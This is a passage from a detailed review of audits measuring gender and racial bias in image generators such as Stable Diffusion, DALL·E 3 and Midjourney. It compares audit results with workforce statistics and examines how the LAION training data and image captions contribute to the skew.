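Other audits of the same models disagree. In Stable Diffusion XL, Gupta and Brown found that 40% of nurses and about 80% of social workers were men, while Ding and colleagues found 5% and 23%, respectively. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Gupta and Brown found that 42% of nurses were men. Girrbach and colleagues tested that model and four other open ones and found that nursing jobs were about 96% female on average, so no single model can have drawn more than about 20% men. Hairdressers and librarians in *Exposing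 Blindspots* were also heavily female.

Classifier error could explain part of this. DeepFace was trained mainly on real photographs, and Ding and colleagues counted with CLIP instead because they expected it to work better on the varied styles of generated pictures. Gupta and Brown report that every picture had a detectable face, but they ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a gender even when it finds no face. One of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels. A random sample of 50 from 20 jobs would include only two or three pictures of nurses, so it could easily miss an error concentrated in one kind of job.

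CLIP could err in the other direction. It processes the whole picture, so it may treat a nurse's uniform as a sign that the wearer is a woman. The composite portraits give some reason to trust Ding and colleagues here. A separate face classifier, given only the blended image, classified the composite social worker as a woman. A blend in which four out of five faces were men should not look like a woman.

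Balestri used DeepFace on large, photorealistic faces and counted 94% women in the output of one Google model, so the tool does not label everyone a man. It may do worse on Gupta and Brown's smaller pictures, which were 512 pixels wide, half the width that Girrbach and colleagues used with the same release. Prompts that ask for someone "at work" produce smaller faces than prompts for a portrait do. Prompt wording and picture size could also have changed whom the models drew, so some of the disagreement may not be labelling error.

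The dispute matters little for programmers and engineers, because both classifiers find that about 90% or more of those pictured are men. The 57.6% figure is much less certain, and so is any theory based on it.

### Exclusion or a general male default?

If generators reproduced only women's exclusion from technology and leadership, they would draw too few women in those fields and roughly the right number elsewhere. If they exaggerated all job stereotypes, they would also draw too few men as nurses. If they drew men by default unless the prompt suggested a woman, they would draw too many men in nearly every job, including hairdressing.

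The evidence that doesn't depend on DeepFace supports a mixture of stereotyping and a male default. In Contreras's study, men were over-represented in all three groups of jobs, which fits a male default. Girrbach and colleagues compared five models with the US workforce in 365 occupations. The models drew a larger share of men than the workforce has in 79–88% of majority-male occupations, but a larger share of women in only 41–63% of majority-female ones. Stereotyping alone would have exaggerated both kinds of majority about equally often, and a male default alone would have reduced nearly all of the female majorities.

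Image generators also underrepresent women in some everyday activities, where exclusion by employers can't be the cause. When Girrbach and colleagues used prompts about such activities, women were only about 13% of the people shown watching television and 10% of those watching films. The researchers cite older findings that young men spend more time than young women on television and video, but the difference would have to be enormous to produce those numbers.

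By Gupta and Brown's figures, women make up about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners and 33% of chief executives. Ding and colleagues found that women were 28.5% of the business executives Stable Diffusion XL drew, but only 2.8% of the janitors. The model under-represents women much more in the lower-status job, which is hard to explain by their exclusion from leadership.

The best evidence of image generators drawing men in jobs held mostly by women comes from Leppälampi and colleagues, who looked at each picture themselves, avoiding the problem of automatic classifiers. In March and April 2024, they made four pictures of each occupation with DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT, and four with its rival Ideogram. They grouped the occupations by women's share of each occupation's workforce in Finland.

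| Women's share of the Finnish workforce | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures | Women in Ideogram's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| 60–90% | 8.9% | 64.8% |
| 40–60% | 3.2% | 48.4% |
| 10–40% | 0% | 34.8% |
| Under 10% | 1.8% | 7.6% |

Even in jobs that are more than 90% female, most of the workers DALL·E 3 drew were men. The researchers also asked DALL·E 3 and Ideogram for students and professors in eleven fields. DALL·E 3 drew one woman among 43 professors and one among 43 students, so an association between men and senior posts can't alone explain why it drew so few women. Ideogram's images did differ by seniority, with women making up 30% of professors and 55% of students.

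Ideogram's shares fell within the real range in every group, so image generators do not necessarily default to men. Results for models called DALL·E 3 also vary. Klassert and colleagues tested a model of that name with different prompts and found about as many women as men overall.

Image generators commonly draw men by default, but not all do. When Balestri prompted models with "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, 94% of the people drawn by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image were women, while 71% of those drawn by OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 were men. FLUX.1-dev, one of the models in the German study, drew more women than men across the occupations tested. Balestri did not test occupations, and a model's default for an unspecified person is weak evidence of how it draws engineers.

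Image generators still strongly associate particular jobs with men or women. Across the jobs Contreras tested, the share of men in the pictures rose closely with the share of men in the workforce (a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a Midjourney test of 67 occupations in which men appeared in 73.9% of pictures. When the prompt named the job, Midjourney drew women for only eleven occupations, and women are the majority in seven of the eight that have official figures. The test used one picture per prompt, so any single result could be due to chance.

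Historical exclusion therefore predicts the direction of the skew for programmers and engineers, but it does not explain why generators also skew toward men when drawing janitors and television viewers, or why DALL·E 3 does so for students. These cases count against a theory limited to technology and leadership, but they do not rule out a broader historical cause. Men outnumber women in web pictures of most social categories, not only prestigious jobs, and a generator could have learned from those pictures to draw men by default.

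### Race follows a different pattern

Image generators usually draw white people by default. In Balestri's study, 96% of the people that both companies' models drew for "a person" and similar prompts were white. The white share varies more by model when the prompt names an occupation. Klassert and colleagues found that with English prompts it ranged from 43% in DALL·E 3 to 91% in Playground v2.5. Switching from English to German prompts raised it from 68% to 97% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

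Gupta and Brown classified 59.1% of the people in their pictures as white. The share was lower for engineers (50.5%) and scientists (54.2%) and higher for judges (68.8%) and librarians (67.2%). They attribute the lower white share in technical roles, including programming, mainly to people whom DeepFace labelled as Asian. This fits the current US workforce, in which Asian workers are over-represented in programming and engineering, but not the idea that generators simply draw technical experts as white.

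White people are 75% of US engineers, but the 50.5% figure does not show that the pictures under-represent them, because DeepFace has separate categories for Middle Eastern and Latino people. Official statistics count most people of Middle Eastern origin, and many Latino people, as white. Adding those two categories to DeepFace's white category gives 74% for the whole set of pictures, close to the 75.7% of US workers whom the government counts as white. That total is only a rough upper limit, since Latino people can be of any race. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace by hand only for gender, so their study does not show how accurate its racial labels are.

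Klassert and colleagues found that, averaged over their five models, the white share was 77% in technical and engineering jobs, about the same as in the other five groups (73% to 79%). Black people were least common in technical jobs (4.8%) and next least common in business and management (5.4%), compared with 7.8% in service and hospitality. One would expect that order if generators reflected a history of exclusion, but the differences are only a few points, and Black people were scarce in every group.

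Stable Diffusion XL draws office workers in general with lighter skin, not specifically people in technical or senior posts. Ding and colleagues measured skin tone in its images on the ten-step Monk scale, where higher numbers are darker. Software engineers averaged 5.3 and business executives 5.6, compared with 6.6 for cab drivers and 7.8 for street vendors. Receptionists and social workers were lighter still, at 5.1.

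*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most detailed comparison with official racial statistics. The researchers made 100 pictures for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames with three models. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the people by race, then compared the results with US Census data for each prompt. Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two models did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo produced the widest range of skin tones but departed furthest from the census overall, so a varied set of people can still be the wrong mix for a given job or place.

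Mucher and colleagues let the institutions that use the audit decide what an unbiased generator would produce, partly because US courts treat racial balancing by public bodies as unconstitutional. They chose each prompt because official statistics exist for it, which limits the method to the categories the census recognises.

### How current the counts are

Audits tend to cover models that are a year or two old. Mucher and colleagues published in November 2026 but tested Imagen 4 Fast, from 2025, and two models from 2024. They also chose fast versions to save money, and the more expensive versions may behave differently. Gupta and Brown published in September 2026, and the newest model they tested in full, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, came out in 2024. Their computer could not run the later 3.5 series.

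In January 2026, Balestri tested a more recent commercial product, GPT Image 1.5, but only with prompts that name no job. None of these audits includes OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 or 2.5. Images 2.0 can reason about a prompt in text before it draws, so an audit of an older OpenAI model is a poor guide to whom it would draw as an engineer.

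## How are women and minorities shown when they do appear?

A generator can show women in about half its images but rarely in some kinds of work, as Runway's Gen-4 did with jobs associated with men. Similarly, a racial group can appear often but in few kinds of job, or with faces so similar that they look like a type instead of individuals. Most audits only measure how often groups appear, so the evidence on these points comes from fewer studies.

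### Who gets which job

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used Stable Diffusion XL with neutral prompts to make 10,000 close-up portraits for each of 32 professions. They sorted the faces into two genders and six racial groups using a classifier they had trained on labelled photographs. In a separate test with prompts that named a race, the classifier's label matched the race in the prompt for 88% of pictures, and least often for Latino faces.

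The table gives 13 of the professions. The classifier labelled everyone else in them Middle Eastern, Latino, Indian or Asian.

| Profession | White | Black | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | 7.0% | 87.5% | 0.1% |
| Soldier | 31.1% | 57.4% | 0.0% |
| Cleaner | 14.1% | 53.5% | 10.1% |
| Janitor | 32.4% | 53.0% | 0.2% |
| Musician | 28.3% | 52.4% | 1.2% |
| Firefighter | 40.5% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
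| Computer engineer | 28.3% | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Programmer | 50.5% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| Professor | 51.9% | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Doctor | 62.3% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Manager | 65.2% | 13.4% | 4.9% |
| Accountant | 80.5% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| Salesperson | 82.4% | 5.2% | 19.0% |

White people were the largest group in 24 of the 32 professions. Black people were the largest group in six, shown in the first six rows of the table. Middle Eastern people were the largest group only among garbage collectors, and Asian people only among sushi chefs, where they made up 92%.

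AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the model associates prestigious jobs with white people and low-income jobs with Black people. The results for cleaners, janitors, security guards, doctors and professors fit that conclusion, but status doesn't explain all the results. White people made up a larger share of the salespeople than of the doctors, and Black people were at least half of the soldiers, musicians and firefighters. Those three jobs, along with cleaner, janitor and security guard, can be described as physical, guarding or performing work about as well as they can be described as low-status.

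Black people made up 15.7% of the programmers in the model's images, more than twice their 6.6% share of US programmers in 2025. Women were mostly missing. Women of all races together made up 0.6% of the programmers, so Black women made up at most 0.6%. Asian and Indian people together made up 11.1%, about half the share classed as Asian in official figures.

Women were the majority in only six of the 32 professions: nurse, secretary, dietitian, fashion model, singer and TV presenter. The last three involve being watched. Everyday scenes show a similar division. In pictures Girrbach and colleagues collected from five models, women appeared mainly in care and in scenes centred on other people, men appeared in technical or physical work, and few women appeared in activities involving money.

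Results for leadership depend heavily on the exact prompt. Women were 4.9% of the managers here, but Ding and colleagues found that they were 28.5% of the business executives generated by the same model.

### "Competent", "intelligent" and "genius"

A prompt can also describe a person's character, such as "competent", without naming a job. There are no official statistics on what share of competent people are women, so a generator that draws competent people as men cannot be matching the workforce.

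Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) tested this in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, a preregistered study (they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data). They generated 1,344 pictures with DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL and Midjourney 6.1, half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, so that a brief change in one product would not determine the result. Every prompt began "color portrait photograph of a", and for 576 pictures it continued with "person", "warm person" or "competent person". One researcher coded each face as a woman or a man. A second independently coded a fifth of the pictures and agreed every time.

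| Women in pictures of a … | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Warm person | 45.3% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Competent person | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% |

Adding "competent" to the prompt reduced women's share in all three products. Overall, it fell from 73.4% to 23.4%. In Stable Diffusion XL, all 64 people in the "competent" images were men. In Midjourney, 42.2% were women, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the gap.

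Two predicted stereotypes did not appear. The researchers expected "person" to produce mostly men, but it produced mostly women in two products and an even split in the third. They also expected "warm" to add women, but it made no significant difference. They suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may have caused the surplus of women. But AlDahoul and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times and got 65% men, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The word "portrait" is a likelier cause, at least for that model. Its default may therefore be a woman for a portrait and a man for a photo, so any single figure for "the default person" is doubtful.

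The drop for "competent" agrees with other tests of words about ability. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked for an intelligent person, the great majority of the pictures showed men, and for a beautiful person, the great majority showed women. White people were the largest group for "intelligent", "beautiful" and "winner". Most of the people drawn for "poor" and "criminal" were Black. For "terrorist", the most common group was Middle Eastern, and none of the 10,000 pictures showed a white person. The association with poverty predates this model. In 2023, *A Friendly Face* found that "poor" was the only adjective for which Midjourney strongly tended to draw men with darker skin.

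In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) examined 26,400 faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium and found that both models systematically associated attractive faces with positive attributes.

Brilliance bias is the tendency to associate exceptional intellect with men, which children begin to pick up by about age six. Shihadeh (2023), in *Gender Bias and CC*, summarises a test of DALL·E, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Craiyon with prompts about brilliance. The images showed men as geniuses more often than women. The imbalance was clearest in Midjourney and DALL·E, according to *Brilliance Bias in Generative AI* (Shihadeh, 2026). Craiyon was a partial exception because it drew more men for "person" than for "genius person". Its male geniuses may reflect a general tendency to draw men more than an association between men and intellect.

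The women who did appear had objects around their heads more often than the men did. Images generated with the word "brilliant" showed more women than men with make-up, jewels and smiles. Some pictures cut off women's faces. Shihadeh suggests that the objects may help to signal that a woman is thinking, but this is speculative. The jewels may have a simpler explanation, since "brilliant" also means shining, but that would not explain why mostly women wore them.

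### Pose, expression and age

Weinmann and colleagues used the other 768 pictures, made with the prompts "man" and "woman", to compare how the generators present men and women. They measured three features that earlier research had linked to women's lower status: how much of the picture the face fills, how strongly the person smiles, and how far the head tilts sideways. Software located points on each face to measure its size and tilt, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 by hand.

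On average, men's faces filled 13% of the picture and women's filled 10%. The difference appeared in DALL·E 3 and Midjourney but not in Stable Diffusion XL, where nearly all the pictures were tight portraits. Older studies of photographs and paintings found the same pattern. Psychologists have associated a smaller face with more attention to the body and less to the mind.

The researchers planned to count smiles, but the counts were useless because everyone DALL·E 3 drew was smiling, as were 97% of the people from Stable Diffusion XL, while only two people from Midjourney were. They instead measured the curve of the lips in images from DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. Women's lips curved by 16.6 degrees and men's by 14.0. Women also tilted their heads more, by an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for men. DALL·E 3 accounted for most of the difference in head tilt. Stable Diffusion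 XL showed a small difference, and the test detected none in Midjourney.

These differences are statistically clear, but two degrees of tilt is hard to see in a single picture. They also don't point specifically to exclusion from technology or leadership. Weinmann and colleagues cite research that found women's heads tilted further in paintings from the fourteenth century onward, and a study that found women smiled more than men across a century of yearbook photographs. Women may also smile more than men when they know someone is watching, as when they sit for a portrait. The generators could have learned these differences from how women pose for pictures, regardless of the women's work.

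The study did not code age, clothing or activity. The best evidence on age comes from the pictures that generators could learn from. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and women looked younger than men on all five sites. Among celebrities whose birth dates are public, women were also younger in actual age, by 6.5 years on IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia.

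The US workforce has no such age gap. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, while Google's pictures of the same industries showed the men as older. The gap in the pictures was slightly wider for jobs with higher status and earnings. The correlations were around 0.1, so status accounts for roughly 1% of the gap's variation between occupations.

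When Guilbeault and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write 34,560 résumés for named applicants, it made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. They did not test image generators, but if generated images follow the same pattern, a woman drawn as an executive would tend to look younger and more junior than a man with the same title.

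### Faces that resemble one another

A group can lack variety even when it appears often. AlDahoul and colleagues noticed this in a small random sample of Middle Eastern people drawn by Stable Diffusion XL. All the men had beards and brown skin, and the women had nearly the same skin tone and appeared to wear traditional clothing. To test it more widely, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each of the six racial groups, naming the race in the prompt. A neural network turned each face into a long list of numbers describing its features, and they compared these lists in pairs:

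similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u and v are the lists for two faces. The top line multiplies their corresponding entries and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of u and v, so that only their patterns affect the score. Two faces with identical patterns score 1, and faces with nothing in common score about 0. For each picture, the researchers averaged its similarity to every other picture of the same race.

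White faces had the lowest average similarity, so they varied most. Middle Eastern faces had the highest, at 0.61, and Latino faces averaged 0.54.

If the network used for this measure learned from photographs of mostly white people, it could be better at telling white faces apart and would then rate other groups as more alike than they look to a person. The researchers did not report the same measurement for real photographs of each group, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from the network. But after they tuned the image model on a more varied set of photographs, the average similarity for Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41. This suggests that the network can detect variety among Middle Eastern faces, and that at least part of the sameness was in the pictures.

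A natural explanation for this sameness is that a phrase like "Middle Eastern man" appears in captions for only a narrow range of pictures, and rarely for one of a clean-shaven Middle Eastern accountant at a desk. Exclusion from particular jobs is a less natural explanation, because the prompts didn't name any jobs.

Text models also reduce the demographic variety within occupations. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four text models write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The models usually gave each occupation one dominant gender and a less varied mix of races than in the real workforce. Nearly all housekeepers were Hispanic, and many occupations had almost no Black workers. White workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points on average, whereas most image audits find them over-represented. An image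 product that uses a text model to add details to prompts could therefore replace a white default with a different stereotype.

### Asking for a woman or a Black person as chief executive

Generators usually produce the gender or race named in a prompt. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) reported that, in a study of occupations, explicitly feminine job titles produced almost only women, while gender-neutral wording reduced the stereotypes only slightly. AlDahoul and colleagues had Stable Diffusion XL draw managers and programmers of both genders in all six racial groups by naming the gender and race in the prompt. They then used those pictures to tune a version of the model that drew women as about half of all managers. When prompts didn't specify gender, the original model drew women in only 4.9% of its pictures of managers.

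*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared pictures of a chief executive from five models before and after rewording the prompts to steer gender and race. The rewording clearly changed who appeared. In the examples shown, Gemini went from a white executive to an Asian woman. Stable Diffusion XL drew a Black executive both times, and the reworded prompt produced a woman. DALL·E 3 and FLUX drew mostly women before and after the rewording.

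Compliance is less reliable when the picture contains a second person. Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, asked DALL·E 3 for one person in a job stereotyped as male and one in a job stereotyped as female, without naming either's gender, and compared the results with pictures of each job alone. They also paired senior and junior posts in the same line of work, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. People recruited online labelled the genders. The study reports a score, the share of people who fit the stereotype minus the share who don't, which converts to these percentages:

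| People who fit the stereotype | Drawn alone | Drawn in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Men in male-typed jobs | 35% | 75% |
| Women in female-typed jobs | 75% | 73% |
| Men in senior posts | 36% | 60% |
| Women in junior posts | 69% | 59% |

When DALL·E 3 drew people in male-typed jobs alone, most were women, but when it drew them next to someone in a female-typed job, three-quarters were men. One possible reason is that the model tends to draw a man and a woman when asked for two people, and must then assign a job to each. The effect was weaker for seniority, and women's share of the junior posts fell in the pairs. The single-person figures are also less certain, because Wan and Chang made only three pictures per role. Even so, an audit that only requests one person at a time could approve a generator that puts men in charge when it draws two people together.

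Image generators do not always show a person in the leading role that the prompt specifies. In Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, Stanford University researcher Ria Kalluri recalls that her team asked DALL·E for a disabled person leading a meeting. It drew a visibly disabled person watching someone else lead. The team published its findings in 2023, and newer models may well do better.

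In one experiment in her thesis, Shihadeh gave Midjourney a photograph of a woman and a job title such as "professor". For roles associated with high intellect, Midjourney consistently made the woman's features more masculine.

Written descriptions of executives also often single out women by mentioning their gender. *How The Story Gets Told*, by the leadership consultancy Russell Reynolds Associates, examined what text models write about chief executives and found that 94% of the confirmed cases of bias were in descriptions of women. The models were seldom negative about women, but they wrote "female CEO" or called a woman the first to hold a post, and rarely described men in a comparable way. If captions on web pictures also mention gender mainly when it is unexpected, an image generator would learn to associate "female CEO" with women and "CEO" with men.

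## How much of the skew comes from the training data?

Captions on web pictures tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, which explains much of why early versions of Stable Diffusion draw so few women in technical jobs. Those versions were trained on LAION, which was public, so researchers could count the people in the training pictures and compare them with the people in the output. The comparisons suggest that most of the gender skew in these models comes from the training pictures and their captions. There is much less evidence on race, and outsiders cannot make the comparison for most commercial products.

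### A count of 200 million people

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most complete count. LAION-400M is an earlier, smaller dataset related to the one used to train Stable Diffusion, with about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Some of the links had died, so the researchers used a copy from September 2022 with 376 million pictures.

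Software drew a box around each person it detected. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. That left about 200 million people in 108 million pictures. Three AI models then labelled the gender of a sample, and the researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes. The models had agreed on almost all of these labels. When people checked 648 pictures, they found no case of the classifier confusing a man with a woman, although it sometimes guessed the gender of someone who was mostly hidden.

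Men were 42% of the people in the boxes and women were 35%. In the remaining boxes, gender was unclear or both men and women appeared. Among people with a clear gender, 55% were men, close to the 57% in the large count of Google Images.

Girrbach and colleagues argue that this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. It may contribute, but it is far too small to explain why Stable Diffusion generates almost no women programmers. That depends on which words accompany pictures of each gender. The dataset gives a model many chances to learn such associations, because only 17% of its pictures of people show both men and women.

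White people were about 28% of those in the boxes, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. Because the classifier could not assign a race to more than half of the people, white people made up more than half of those it labeled. The race labels are less certain than the gender labels. Two human checkers agreed with each other on race only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier.

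Some racial associations in the captions resemble those in generated pictures. The researchers searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. In the pictures with matching captions, Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often as in the whole dataset, Black people 51% more often and white people 22% less often. Stable Diffusion XL, which was trained on different data, produced similar associations when prompted for pictures of criminals and terrorists.

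The evidence is weaker for work and leadership. The researchers had a language model describe each person and looked for topics that were unusually common for each group. "Management" was among the topics for white men, "work/labour" for Southeast Asian men and "poverty/hunger" for Black women. But Mormonism also appeared for Latino men and modifying computer hardware for Middle Eastern women, so any single topic could be a quirk of the method.

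### What an R² of 0.64 means

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether these associations predict what a model generates. They used 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then generated up to 100 usable pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", and calculated women's share again.

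If the training data determine the output, words that accompany more women in LAION should also produce more women in the generated pictures. The researchers fitted a straight line to the two sets of shares and measured how well it predicted the output:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 0 means that the line predicts no better than guessing the average for every word, and an R² of 1 means that it predicts perfectly. The R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. CLIP does not generate images, so the researchers measured whether it matched each word more closely to pictures of women or of men. Its R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the test pictures, and was highest with pictures from LAION.

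The paper summarises this as predicting 60–70% of gender bias, but R² doesn't measure how much of the bias the data cause. Suppose women appear in 20%, 50% and 80% of the training pictures for three jobs, and in 0%, 30% and 60% of the generated ones. A straight line predicts the output perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the generator shows 20 percentage points fewer women in every job. R² would also be 1 if the output were 5%, 50% and 95%, which exaggerates the stereotypes of both the male-dominated and the female-dominated job. A high R² therefore shows that the data predict which jobs have more women than others, but not whether the generator has added a general male default or made every stereotype stronger.

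The training data may also explain part of the remaining 36%. A word can pick up an association with men indirectly, from other words that often appear alongside it, and the researchers did not count such links. Some of the 36% is chance, since 100 pictures give only a rough estimate of a share, and some is probably labelling error. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The comparison is approximate because Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger dataset than the one the researchers analysed. They assume that the mix of words and people is similar in both.

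The correlation does not prove that LAION caused the skew. Stable Diffusion 1 processes prompts with a version of CLIP that OpenAI trained on pictures it has not published. If those pictures have associations similar to LAION's, some of the skew could come from them, and so from training data that no one has counted. Even so, a correlation of 0.80 across more than two thousand words would be hard to explain if the skew came mainly from later design choices, because those choices would have had to reproduce LAION's pattern word by word.

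The researchers tried to do the same for race, but too few pictures paired these words with people who were not white, so they could not tell whether the racial skew comes from the training data.

### From a fifth of engineers to almost none

R² does not measure the size of a skew, so the percentages themselves also need to be compared. Seshadri and colleagues compared them for 62 occupations. For each one, they took 500 random training pictures whose captions mentioned the job, and generated 500 pictures with each of four neutral prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer".

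The table shows five of the occupations. The output figures are averages over the four prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Positive amplification means the output is more uneven than the training pictures. The workforce figures are for the United States, and those for janitors and hairdressers are the ones Gupta and Brown used.

| Occupation | Women in the job | Women in the training pictures | Women in the output | Amplification |
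|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 17% | 20.6% | 1.0% | +19.6 points |
| Programmer | 18.5% | 23.0% | 0.1% | +22.9 points |
| Chief executive | 33.0% | 15.0% | 5.3% | +9.7 points |
| Janitor | 29% | 20.4% | 6.2% | +14.2 points |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 79.2% | 96.2% | +17.0 points |

The training pictures show women as about a fifth of engineers and programmers, which is close to their share of those jobs or slightly above it. The absence of women engineers from the generated images therefore arises between the training pictures and the output. For chief executives, the training pictures are further from the official figures. Women are 15% of the people in those pictures, less than half their share of all US chief executives but three times their share of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. That fits the idea that press photographs mostly show the heads of large companies.

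The training pictures can also explain why some versions of Stable Diffusion draw a larger share of women pilots than the profession has. Women were 30.4% of the pilots in the training sample, so the generator could have learned the higher share from those pictures without a developer intervening. Someone who knew only the workforce figure might wrongly infer that a developer had.

Amplification averaged 12.57 points across the occupations and prompts. This average leaves out occupations where the majority changed from one gender to the other, which include some of the largest departures from the training data. In version 1.4, the majority changed in nine occupations with every prompt. Women were 65% of supervisors in the training pictures but only 14% in the output. Graphic designers, painters, dentists and tutors also went from mostly women to mostly men, while the reverse happened for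 athletes, authors, assistants and reporters.

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, found similarly mixed results with a different method. They used CLIP instead of captions to find 1.83 million LAION images that appeared to show people in one of more than 150 occupations. Stable Diffusion 1.5 amplified the gender imbalance in these images for 56% of occupations, matched it for 22% and reduced it for 22%.

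The method Friedrich and colleagues used may understate amplification. When they tested CLIP separately, it associated pictures of men more closely with engineering and pictures of women more closely with caregiving. If CLIP also recognises a man as an engineer more readily than a woman, it will select too many men from the training data, and the output will look closer to the data than it is. The researchers conclude that the difference is hard to attribute to any one component.

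### Captions that mark the exception

In theory, a generator that learned to imitate its training data should not make an imbalance much worse. Seshadri and colleagues call it a paradox that generators appear to do so, and they attribute the paradox to the usual comparison using the wrong part of the data.

A generator can appear to amplify the skew in its training data when the training captions differ from the prompt. In one example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated pictures. But many of the captions reveal the person's gender, and the prompt does not. Among training pictures whose captions leave gender out, women are also 10% of the engineers, so the generator adds no skew relative to the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

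The full results are less clear than the example. With most prompts, women made up less than 3% of the engineers drawn by both versions of Stable Diffusion that the researchers tested. Only version 1.5 reached about 10%, and only with one prompt. If 10% is the right figure for captions that omit gender, those captions explain only part of the drop.

The captions for mechanics show how this happens. In the training sample, 68% of the captions for women mechanics revealed gender, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name. Only 30% of the captions for men did. Women were 17.6% of the mechanics, so a thousand such pictures would include 176 women and 824 men. Removing every caption that reveals gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men:

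56 / (56 + 577) ≈ 9%

Women's share of the remaining pictures is half what it was. The model learns what a "female mechanic" looks like from most of the pictures of women, and what a "mechanic" of unspecified gender looks like mainly from pictures of men. The separation is not complete, because both kinds of caption contain the word "mechanic", but a prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles the captions that mostly accompany men.

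Beyond mechanics, captions were also less likely to mention that someone was a woman in jobs where the pictures showed more women (a correlation of −0.46 across the occupations). Exclusion can therefore affect the output both by reducing the number of women in the pictures and by making the remaining women unusual enough that captions mention their gender, so their pictures aren't labeled with the job title alone.

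To find out how much amplification this could explain, Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions worded increasingly like the prompts. They found these captions using a language model that was not part of Stable Diffusion, so that Stable Diffusion's biases would not influence the selection.

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 points |
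| Only captions that do not reveal gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded like the prompts that do not reveal gender | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts, gender not revealed | 2.05 points |

Using captions worded like the prompt helps partly because job titles have several meanings. "President" in a random caption may refer to the head of a company, a basketball team or a charity. Given "A photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion tends to draw the leader of a country, often the United States, and the training captions closest to that prompt are about men such as Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush. The generator draws far fewer women as presidents than the random captions would suggest, but this reflects women's exclusion from leadership quite directly,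 since only men have been US president.

The figure of 0.68 is the most striking and needs the most care, because more than half of the captions reveal the person's gender. When such a caption became the prompt, the generator drew the right gender 98% of the time, which shows that it follows instructions but not that it has learned the right proportions. The last row is a fairer test because its captions do not reveal gender, though they can still contain clues such as clothing or a beard. Amplification there is 2.05 points. Memorised pictures probably don't explain the low figures, because rewording the captions made little difference (0.69 points overall and 2.49 where gender was not revealed).

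People do not write prompts that look like web captions, so the row with 4.35 points, about a third of the original amplification, best describes ordinary use. For the prompts asking for a face or a smiling person, the remaining amplification was small enough to be due to chance. For "A portrait photo of" it was still 8.72 points, and the captions do not explain that amount.

The finding changes the explanation for the skew more than the estimate of its size. Someone who asks for a programmer still gets a man almost every time, even though women were nearly a quarter of the programmers in the training pictures. But much of the imbalance was already in how the captions described those women. A developer who added thousands of pictures captioned "female programmer" might raise women's share of the dataset but hardly change the results when someone asks only for a "programmer".

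### A generator more male and less white than LAION

AlDahoul and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion XL. They compared 10,000 pictures of "a person" with 88,714 faces from a high-resolution part of LAION-5B.

| | Faces from LAION | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 65% |
| White people | 63% | 47% |

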